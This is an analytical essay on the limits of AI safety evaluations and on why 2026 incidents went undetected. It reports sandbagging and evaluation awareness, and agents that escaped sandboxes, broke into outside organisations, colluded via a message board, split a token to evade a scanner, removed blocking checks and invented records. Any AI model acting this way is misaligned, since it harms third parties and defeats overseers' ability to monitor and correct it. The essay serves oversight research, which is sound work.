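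Evaluation results also depend on which version of the model is tested. The Mythos Preview checkpoint that completed "Cooling Tower" was newer than the one in AISI's previous reports, and AISI warns that big jumps in ability don't always require a new release. If a developer tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one, the results may not apply to the released model.

Anthropic warned in November that a model's score can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and on the order of the answers, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026). A model that scores slightly below a threshold might therefore have exceeded it if the questions had been formatted differently.

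### Tasks that leave out the relevant skill

A model may do well on every separate skill but be unable to combine them, or the reverse. Dig.watch reported that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", however. Chance or the newer Mythos checkpoint may explain that, but evaluators could not have told from the narrow tasks alone that one model could also complete "Cooling Tower".

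According to AISI, the ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. This makes them easier to attack than a well-defended network, so a good score may overstate what a model could do against a bank. But the ranges probably understate other dangers, because a test that runs one agent at a time can't measure what hundreds of agents can do when they work together, as they did against Hugging Face.

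Some dangers appear only over a long sequence of actions. OpenAI's long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a security scanner blocked it because its request contained a login token. According to OpenAI, the model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran. Tests of conversation can miss dangers for a similar reason. In advice that Ryan describes, Anthropic points out that a model that refuses a harmful request outright may comply by the fifth message if the user escalates gradually.

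A test also stops being informative once models can complete every task in it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this has happened to the company's best task-based evaluations of automated AI research. Anthropic could no longer tell from the scores whether a new model was slightly or vastly better than the last.

Evaluators need new, harder tasks to keep up with rapid progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models improve by a factor of about 2.4 in half a year, so tasks that are hard in January may be close to useless by summer.

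### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, built test environments that gave models opportunities for covert action, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They found covert action in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Researchers still disagree about the motive. Some experiments suggest that o3 underperformed partly because it was confused about what the testers wanted, rather than because it was trying to protect itself.

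For a safety decision, why a model sandbags matters less than whether testers would notice. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations. The transcripts came from the final model and two partly trained snapshots. Including the snapshots was sensible because a model that learned to sandbag late in training might have performed better earlier. But the grader could detect only sandbagging that showed in the transcripts. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic assumes a sandbagging model would probably mention its plan at least once in its visible reasoning. He doubts that this will remain true of more capable models.

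Another result for the same model shows that low scores are hard to interpret. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a harmful side task, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor in two conditions. Anthropic ruled out refusal and considered sandbagging very unlikely, because the model had scored highly in other settings. Those high scores are reasonable evidence against general sandbagging, but they would be weaker evidence against sandbagging only where a high score might have unwelcome consequences.

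### Models that recognise a test

Even without sandbagging, a model may produce a misleading result because it behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how an environment rewards, grades or oversees the model, rather than about the task. Its researchers found that metagaming increased over parts of the training of o3 and newer models, although that training was meant to improve capabilities. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

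Models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). The problem is getting worse with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so those monitors may be less likely to notice when it suspects a test.

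OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, that models behave well in tests and badly in real use, and OpenAI calls it somewhat surprising. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. An agent might treat a warning in an artificial environment as an obstacle that the testers want it to get past, but heed the same warning in real work.

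OpenAI's summary gives no rates, so the size of the gap is unknown. Its direction is still useful, because it shows that evaluators can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. The bias depends on what the model thinks is being tested. It may behave better than it would in real use if it suspects a test of obedience, but worse if it suspects a hacking puzzle. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in production. Such scores can therefore help a developer choose between two models, even if they give a poor estimate of how often either will misbehave.

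Making tests more realistic temporarily helps keep models from recognizing them. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. For agent tasks, another model simulates the tools' responses. Because the tasks come from real users, they contain fewer artificial cues, but an inconsistent response from a simulated tool can still reveal the test. Newer models may also recognize a test environment that seemed realistic to older ones.

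### Models in use before release

Many evaluations take place shortly before a model's release, when the developer's staff may already have used it for months. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2, which staff "heavily used" to write software, generate training data and automate engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An evaluation just before the release of such a model would come too late to prevent accidents during internal use.

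OpenAI evaluated its long-running model before giving staff limited access, but the tests missed the sandbox escape, the split token and similar failures. OpenAI then paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added a monitor that reads a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

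That judgement looks too lenient in at least one case. The model tried to run a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, and the harm was small only because the command happened to time out before it took effect. It would be better to judge severity by what would have happened if the command had run.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it and Hugging Face matched the stolen credentials. The good record of one internal deployment did not reveal the risk from agents in OpenAI's cyber evaluations.

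Outside evaluators have begun to look directly at how developers use AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering one month from 16 February. It focused on rogue deployment, in which agents operate without their developer's authorisation. Unlike a release test, an assessment tied to a period can cover models that may never go on sale. But it needs repeating, because a company may start using a stronger model soon after the assessment ends.

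### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^1000. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%. In 10 million uses, that would mean 30,000 failures. For large numbers of runs, the limit is close to three divided by the number of runs:

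| Clean runs | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate might be zero. But a developer would need about 30 million runs without a failure to lower the upper limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses. Few evaluations of long agent tasks include close to that many runs.

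The formula also assumes that each run provides new information. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with ten repeats each. If the scenario fully determines whether the model fails, the repeats add nothing. The testers really have 100 observations, and the limit rises to 3%. Usually the repeats are partly informative. A standard approximation for the effective number of runs is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

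where *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *r* is the correlation between repeats. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 runs are worth about 182, which gives a limit of roughly 1.6%, or 160,000 failures in 10 million uses.

Realism matters even more. Suppose the test scenarios resemble 99% of real use, and in the remaining 1% the model fails one time in five. That produces 20,000 failures in 10 million uses. A million more runs without a failure on the same scenarios would lower the calculated limit but would not prevent any of those 20,000 failures. A similar problem arises if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. If this happens in nine runs out of ten, only 100 of the 1,000 runs provide much evidence about real use, and if it happens in every run, none do.

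The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. Checking automatic graders against human experts, which Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends, may therefore be more useful than extra runs.

A clean testing record can guarantee little. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no models in tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. It was announcing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents in one of AISI's own cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. The earlier statement may have been accurate about the models available at the time, but it could not cover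 more capable ones.

When failures are rare, searching for them can be more productive than counting clean runs. Through adversarial auditing, OpenAI found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. Such a search shows that a failure is possible and gives the developer a case to add to its regular tests, but it can't measure how often the failure will happen because the auditor deliberately provokes it.

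### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic tries to combine all this evidence in a single argument. Its August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent break-ins by its models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that the known forms of misalignment would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment had been missed. The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on alignment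 tests. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

METR reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. It agreed mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because it found Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training reliable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

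A conclusion can be right even if the evidence offered for it is poor, and METR's doubt about the methods is a serious one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the assessment would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it is high. After a report of "low", the chance that the risk is high is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

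The assessment provides very little information. If it gave a "low" rating only 5% of the time when the risk was high, the same result would reduce the chance that the risk was high to 0.6%. How reassuring a "low" rating is depends on how likely the assessment was to detect a high risk.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions. The reviewers could judge whether the argument held together, but they lacked the broader access needed to test Anthropic's evidence themselves.

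A second review, in November, weakened the main reason for reassurance. It covered automated research and development, in which AI models speed up the creation of their successors. In its report, Anthropic said the point of concern would be a doubling of the pace of progress, and judged that this had not happened, though with less confidence than before. METR, which had much greater access to internal data, again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

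In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. If limited capability is the best reason to think the risk is low, rapid progress means that reason will soon stop holding. The case for low risk would then have to rest on evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR considered inadequate.

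### Dangers that testing found in time

Claude Mythos is the strongest example in favor of capability evaluations. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes him as saying that the delay probably lost Anthropic much of its lead of several months over competitors.

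Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and at first gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. The model could find serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix important software before attackers could use a similar model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* considers it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially withheld entirely from the public. OpenAI held back GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless, as a general precaution, whereas Anthropic held back Mythos because the model had demonstrated a specific ability.

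Independent evidence is important here because a company can gain attention by describing its own product as too dangerous to sell. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks and called the model a step up over previous frontier models. Large technology and security firms also worked with the model and could check whether the flaws it found were real.

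Conditions were unusually favourable. The danger showed up as success at a task, so evaluators didn't have to prove that anything was absent. Anyone with the right skills could verify a software flaw. The main threat was misuse by customers, which a developer can postpone by not selling the model. None of these conditions would hold for a model that hid its abilities or caused damage during internal work. Holding back a release also doesn't prevent accidents in testing. SiliconANGLE noted that an unreleased model carried out one of Claude's break-ins at outside organisations.

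Even when developers find a dangerous capability in time, their response to it may not work. Developers had known for some time that their models might help people make chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic used classifiers, automatic filters that screen for dangerous content, to reduce the risk. In August it disclosed a gap in these classifiers that no one at the company had noticed for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, because the earlier rating had assumed a safeguard that was not fully in place.

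## How do organisation and coordination affect what is noticed?

OpenAI staff had noticed parts of what the company's agents were doing on at least three occasions before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but none of these observations led anyone to stop the agents permanently. Sociologists who study accidents have described this kind of failure for decades, and ideas from two of them, Barry Turner and Diane Vaughan, help explain it.

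### Warnings before accidents

Turner studied British accident inquiries and argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters typically follow an incubation period, in which people overlook or misread a growing number of events that conflict with their beliefs about the dangers around them. Often different groups hold different pieces of the information, or a clear and familiar problem takes up everyone's attention while a vaguer, more serious one goes unexamined.

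Vaughan's study of the loss of a NASA space shuttle, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), introduced two related terms. Normalisation of deviance is a gradual loosening of standards. Engineers see something behave in a way it shouldn't, find a reason to accept it, and judge the next anomaly more leniently because no disaster followed. Structural secrecy means that ordinary features of an organisation, such as specialised teams and layers of management, keep information from the people who need it without anyone trying to hide it.

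To demonstrate structural secrecy, it's enough to show that one group had information that another needed but lacked. Normalisation of deviance is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that people kept meeting the same anomaly and grew more tolerant of it. The events of 2026 provide good evidence of structural secrecy but only hints of normalisation.

Both authors worked backwards from disasters, and a warning looks much clearer to someone who knows what came next. A fair judgement of whether OpenAI's staff should have reacted sooner would depend on how many similar alerts they had investigated and found harmless. OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't give that number.

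### Inside OpenAI

The company's August technical report does make it possible to reconstruct who noticed what:

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An unnamed internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Security responders | Agents scanning the research network for ways into other machines, and using the software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
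| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents with administrator control of the store | Took the store offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Security responders | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Stopped the tests |

The message board is the clearest example of structural secrecy. Responders found it on 27 June, and nothing suggests that anyone concealed it. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that eight days later its existence was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

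The response in early July also fits Turner's point about clear problems crowding out vague ones. Staff found a compromised server, a familiar kind of security problem, and dealt with it competently. They removed the login the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of the software and reported the flaw to the software's manufacturer. But they didn't ask why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating, and within two days of the restart the agents had found another way to cooperate.

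OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour doesn't always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories", which is plausible. A security engineer who sees a network scan during a hacking test may reasonably conclude that the model is doing what the testers asked. An alignment researcher would probably have found the notes between agents more alarming, but might not have known that the same agents could take over a server.

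Yet another group had some of the relevant knowledge. The ExploitGym paper says that some of the test's tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Someone who knew about both these tasks and the board could have guessed that the agents were looking for a way to cheat.

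Staff may also have become used to models cheating, a form of normalisation of deviance. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common and long-standing problem. Most of it is mild, such as finding an answer on a public website, and developers sometimes want a model to take shortcuts. However, OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue, so it's impossible to tell whether they had become too tolerant, lacked information or made a poor judgement.

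#### Who could stop a run?

It isn't clear who had the authority to stop the tests in June. The on-call staff gave advice, and OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending activity, which suggests they were unclear before.

For the most severe alerts, the company now also expects on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the 27 June alert had counted as most severe, this rule would have favoured a pause, because responders had traced it to real activity by agents.

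Suppose an escape would do 1,000 times as much harm as a day's pause. A pause is then worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing an escape. But most of the harm from an escape would fall on people other than the one deciding whether to pause. If that person counts only a tenth of the harm, a pause seems worthwhile only when the chance exceeds 1%. A rule that makes pausing the default partly corrects for this.

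A security tool raised an alarm two weeks before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this additional alarm would have helped only if the people who received it had responded differently.

All of this comes from OpenAI's account of its own conduct, and no outsider has published a check of the organisational part. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's investigation process and the earlier incidents from training were outside its scope. The period METR covered included the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

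### Anthropic and its contractor

When a developer hires a contractor to build its tests, each may assume the other has checked something. All four of Claude's break-ins happened in tests built by the contractor Irregular. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies over internet access. The prompts told Claude it had no internet connection, but the machines did have one. Anthropic has given the only detailed account so far, and says Irregular was also investigating.

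The misunderstanding lasted at least six months, from January until late July. Either company could have discovered it by trying to open an outside web page from a test machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on the environment's set-up to contain models. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its monitoring programme had neglected evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

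The transcripts contained direct evidence of the mistake. In the case with the most serious effects, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs and eventually recognised in all four that the company's systems were real. An unreleased research model reached the same conclusion about its target and stopped. According to Anthropic, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in the January case after it was unable to abort its task. The models had written down what both companies needed to know, but nobody was reading their reasoning at the time. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

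This is a good example of an incubation period. It is also evidence of structural secrecy, because the warnings were in records that neither company was examining closely. It doesn't show normalisation of deviance, because nobody had noticed the anomaly and decided to accept it.

Anthropic now asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network set-up before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run as it happens. Prompts should tell a model that it *should not* use the internet, not that it *cannot*. This change is sensible because the instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the machine, whereas the old claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to believe that real systems are simulated.

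The new rules leave most of the checking to the partner, and a partner that has misunderstood what Anthropic wants may check for the wrong thing. Anthropic has also promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. A connection test by Anthropic's own staff would take little work and wouldn't depend on the two companies understanding each other.

Contracts can also help information cross this boundary. A law firm writing on Mondaq advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and spread to theirs. Such a clause wouldn't have helped Claude's victims, though, because they had no connection with Irregular's tests.

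### Developers, victims and governments

Information moved even less easily between organisations that had no working relationship. According to Mondaq, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. After their first contact, the two companies took three days to compare evidence. A direct line between their security teams might have shortened this, although OpenAI had no reason to suspect its own agents until the alert of 19 July.

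It was sometimes hard to reach the right person. Anthropic tried to notify the victims of its first three known break-ins on 27 July, and three days later it still hadn't reached one of them. OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat unread in a mailbox for a day and a half. DseWiki's moderator had no way of knowing that an AI developer had caused the strange edits, let alone which one to contact. These isolated cases don't show how often notices are delayed or missed.

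Public disclosure did more to spread information than any direct contact. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. Evidence had been in its records since April, but no one had a reason to look for it before the announcement.

The Mondaq analysis concludes that in both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and examined it only after an unrelated event. This describes Anthropic's case well but OpenAI's less well, because an alert from OpenAI's own network started the investigation that connected its agents to Hugging Face. But the analysis is right that detection requires someone to query the logs as well as keep them.

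Detailed disclosures can also improve other companies' tests. Anthropic used OpenAI's public account to build a simulation based on parts of the Hugging Face attack, and also recreated its own incidents. Across these tests, Claude Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to attack outsiders or leave its sandbox. In the recreation of Mythos 5's own break-in, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

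Developers therefore have good reason to want their competitors to disclose incidents, but less reason to disclose their own, since publication invites bad press and, in OpenAI's case, a lawsuit that relies partly on facts the company itself reported. Anthropic urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews, but developers can also choose to wait, as Google's long silence about Gemini shows.

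### Who owns detection, and who has a deadline?

OpenAI has several bodies with some responsibility for safety. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses the capabilities of frontier models and whether their safeguards are adequate. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI also had a Preparedness team for dangerous capabilities. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in 2025 the company distributed preparedness work across several teams and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders rotate every year.

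In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this to the technology site TNW. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains that both sides agree that senior staff in different teams lead the work on areas such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety.

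Spreading the work across teams can help, because specialists in hacking are more likely to recognise a new form of hacking. But it also creates more places where a warning can get lost between teams. There is no evidence that the reorganisation caused the failures of May to July. Those failures concerned incidents during training and testing, while the Preparedness team mainly assessed capabilities.

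Another worry is that the people who find problems may depend on people with release deadlines. There is some evidence of this kind of pressure at Anthropic, which by spring 2026 was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers had to judge each environment that the automated system flagged, and some dismissed valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say whether deadlines influenced these reviewers. They may have been overloaded, or seen so many false alarms that they stopped expecting real ones, which would be close to normalisation of deviance.

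Known faults in Anthropic's models raise a similar question. The company had described milder forms of recklessness in earlier system cards, such as Mythos Preview using low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Continuing to build on the same methods after publishing a fault could be a sign that standards had slipped. But Anthropic did not always put deadlines first. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after it saw signs of cheating, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs.

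OpenAI's cyber tests resumed the day after the rebuilt store came online, in the same month that the company released GPT-5.6, one of the models under test. The timing raises the suspicion that a deadline influenced the decision to resume, but OpenAI's technical report doesn't attribute the decision to one.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The firings matter for detection because much of what outsiders know about the attack came from cooperation between OpenAI's staff and METR.

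OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It didn't publish details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

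The researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He thinks the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

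Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the fullest account. In September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Balesni says investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's investigation, and asked to see staff messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some researchers had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

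Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

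The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to investigate a leak and still discourage its staff from reporting danger. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published figures on whether staff now raise fewer concerns. Still, an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong might understandably avoid METR altogether. California's whistleblower protection covers disclosures to authorities and suitable managers, but not to outside evaluators.

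In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz notes that the company would say this whether or not it meant it, and he regards clear rules as an early test of whether it did. Anthropic has gone further in this respect. Its agreement with METR over the Claude break-ins lets employees share confidential information, and under a broader arrangement in October it told staff to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as the design of its models.

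The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

Outside evaluators face a milder form of the same pressure. METR acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with developers. While writing its report on Hugging Face, it was aware that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions.

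### One owner or several detectors?

The case for central control is that someone has to combine what different teams know. Suppose three teams each hold one clue to an incident, and each independently passes its clue to a central team half the time. The central team gets all three clues only 12.5% of the time. If each team passes on its clue 90% of the time, that rises to 73%. With a shared record, OpenAI's on-call staff might have known in June that agents had already used the message board and reached the internet in May.

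But a central team's mistakes can affect everyone. The 27 June responders knew about the message board and still advised that the run could continue. If every later warning had gone to the same people, they might have interpreted it the same way. Central control also makes normalisation of deviance more dangerous, because there may be nobody left with stricter standards.

Using several detectors helps most when they miss different incidents. Suppose that each of two detectors finds 70% of incidents. If their misses are independent, together they find 91%, which is 21 percentage points more than either finds alone. Now suppose that both always miss the same quarter of incidents, but their misses are otherwise independent. Each must then catch about 93% of the rest to reach 70% overall, and together they find just under 75%, a gain of less than five points.

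Claude's break-ins show that people and software can share a blind spot. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they accepted what Claude wrote as evidence of what it believed, an interpretation they later withdrew. Adding another monitor that relied on the same reasoning would therefore have helped little, whereas Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

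The most useful discoveries of the summer often came from people outside the original search. Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, noticed it. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, after its own scan had missed it. These examples support independent detection, but there are only a few, and nobody has compared developers that centralise detection with similar ones that don't.

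More detectors also produce more alarms, and Anthropic's reviewers were already dismissing valid ones. Independence is therefore most valuable for noticing problems, while a single team is better placed to combine the evidence afterwards. OpenAI plans roughly this division, with overlapping, independent security controls and a centralised response. But if only the central team can stop a run, a mistake like the one in June can still let the agents continue. OpenAI is working on a partial remedy that would end an evaluation automatically when the people on call don't respond. It wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when they responded but misjudged what they saw.

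## Why have legal detection duties fallen short in other fields?

Auditors and researchers have measured how well some government programmes that predate frontier AI find or report dangers. NASA missed a deadline for finding asteroids mainly because it lacked money and telescopes. The US road safety agency received evidence of a deadly fault in General Motors cars for a decade without recognising the pattern. Doctors and nurses report only a small share of harmful drug reactions, partly because reporting takes time and brings them little benefit. US pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes until an agency that could not punish them began collecting the reports.

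### NASA's asteroid survey

In 2005, Congress set NASA the goal of detecting 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that 24% had been found by September 2014 and about 45% by April 2025. If the share rose steadily between those dates, it was roughly 37% when the deadline passed.

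The percentages depend on how many objects exist, which NASA has estimated at about 25,000. An earlier audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), put the 2014 share at only about 10%. *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says* reports that a NASA manager had given a figure of 15% several years before. The audit's figure is hard to reconcile with either that one or the later one.

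The asteroid search never had enough money to meet its 2020 deadline. NASA estimated that the search would cost $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years, but its asteroid programme received about $4 million a year until 2009, which would have provided only about $60 million over 15 years. The budget reached $40 million in 2014, but a 2010 National Academy of Sciences study, quoted by the Rubin Observatory (2021), had already found that the government hadn't funded the survey and that the deadline was unrealistic.

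The telescopes were also inadequate. To get from 24% to 90%, NASA had to find about 16,500 more objects in just over six years, or about 2,600 a year. In the peak year, 2016, only 564 were found, according to *NASA Wants a New Space Telescope to Hunt Asteroids*. Better management alone couldn't have raised that rate almost fivefold. Telescopes on the ground struggle to find dark asteroids, which reflect little visible light, and asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction, which are hidden by its glare.

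The programme was also poorly organised. In 2014 auditors found that one official ran it from headquarters with no staff, though he thought the job needed at least four to six people. The year before, he had overseen $20.5 million and 64 grants, contracts and other awards. The programme had no plan with milestones or cost estimates. It awarded $6.5 million to a survey team whose ability to find asteroids had fallen steeply. It had formal partnerships with two private organisations, but none with the Defense Department or the National Science Foundation, whose telescopes could have helped.

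These weaknesses probably made the shortage of money worse, because managers couldn't say how much they needed without a costed plan. The later audit also describes a problem with the duty's placement, which makes planetary defence compete for funds with missions aimed at scientific discovery. Many scientists value those missions more highly.

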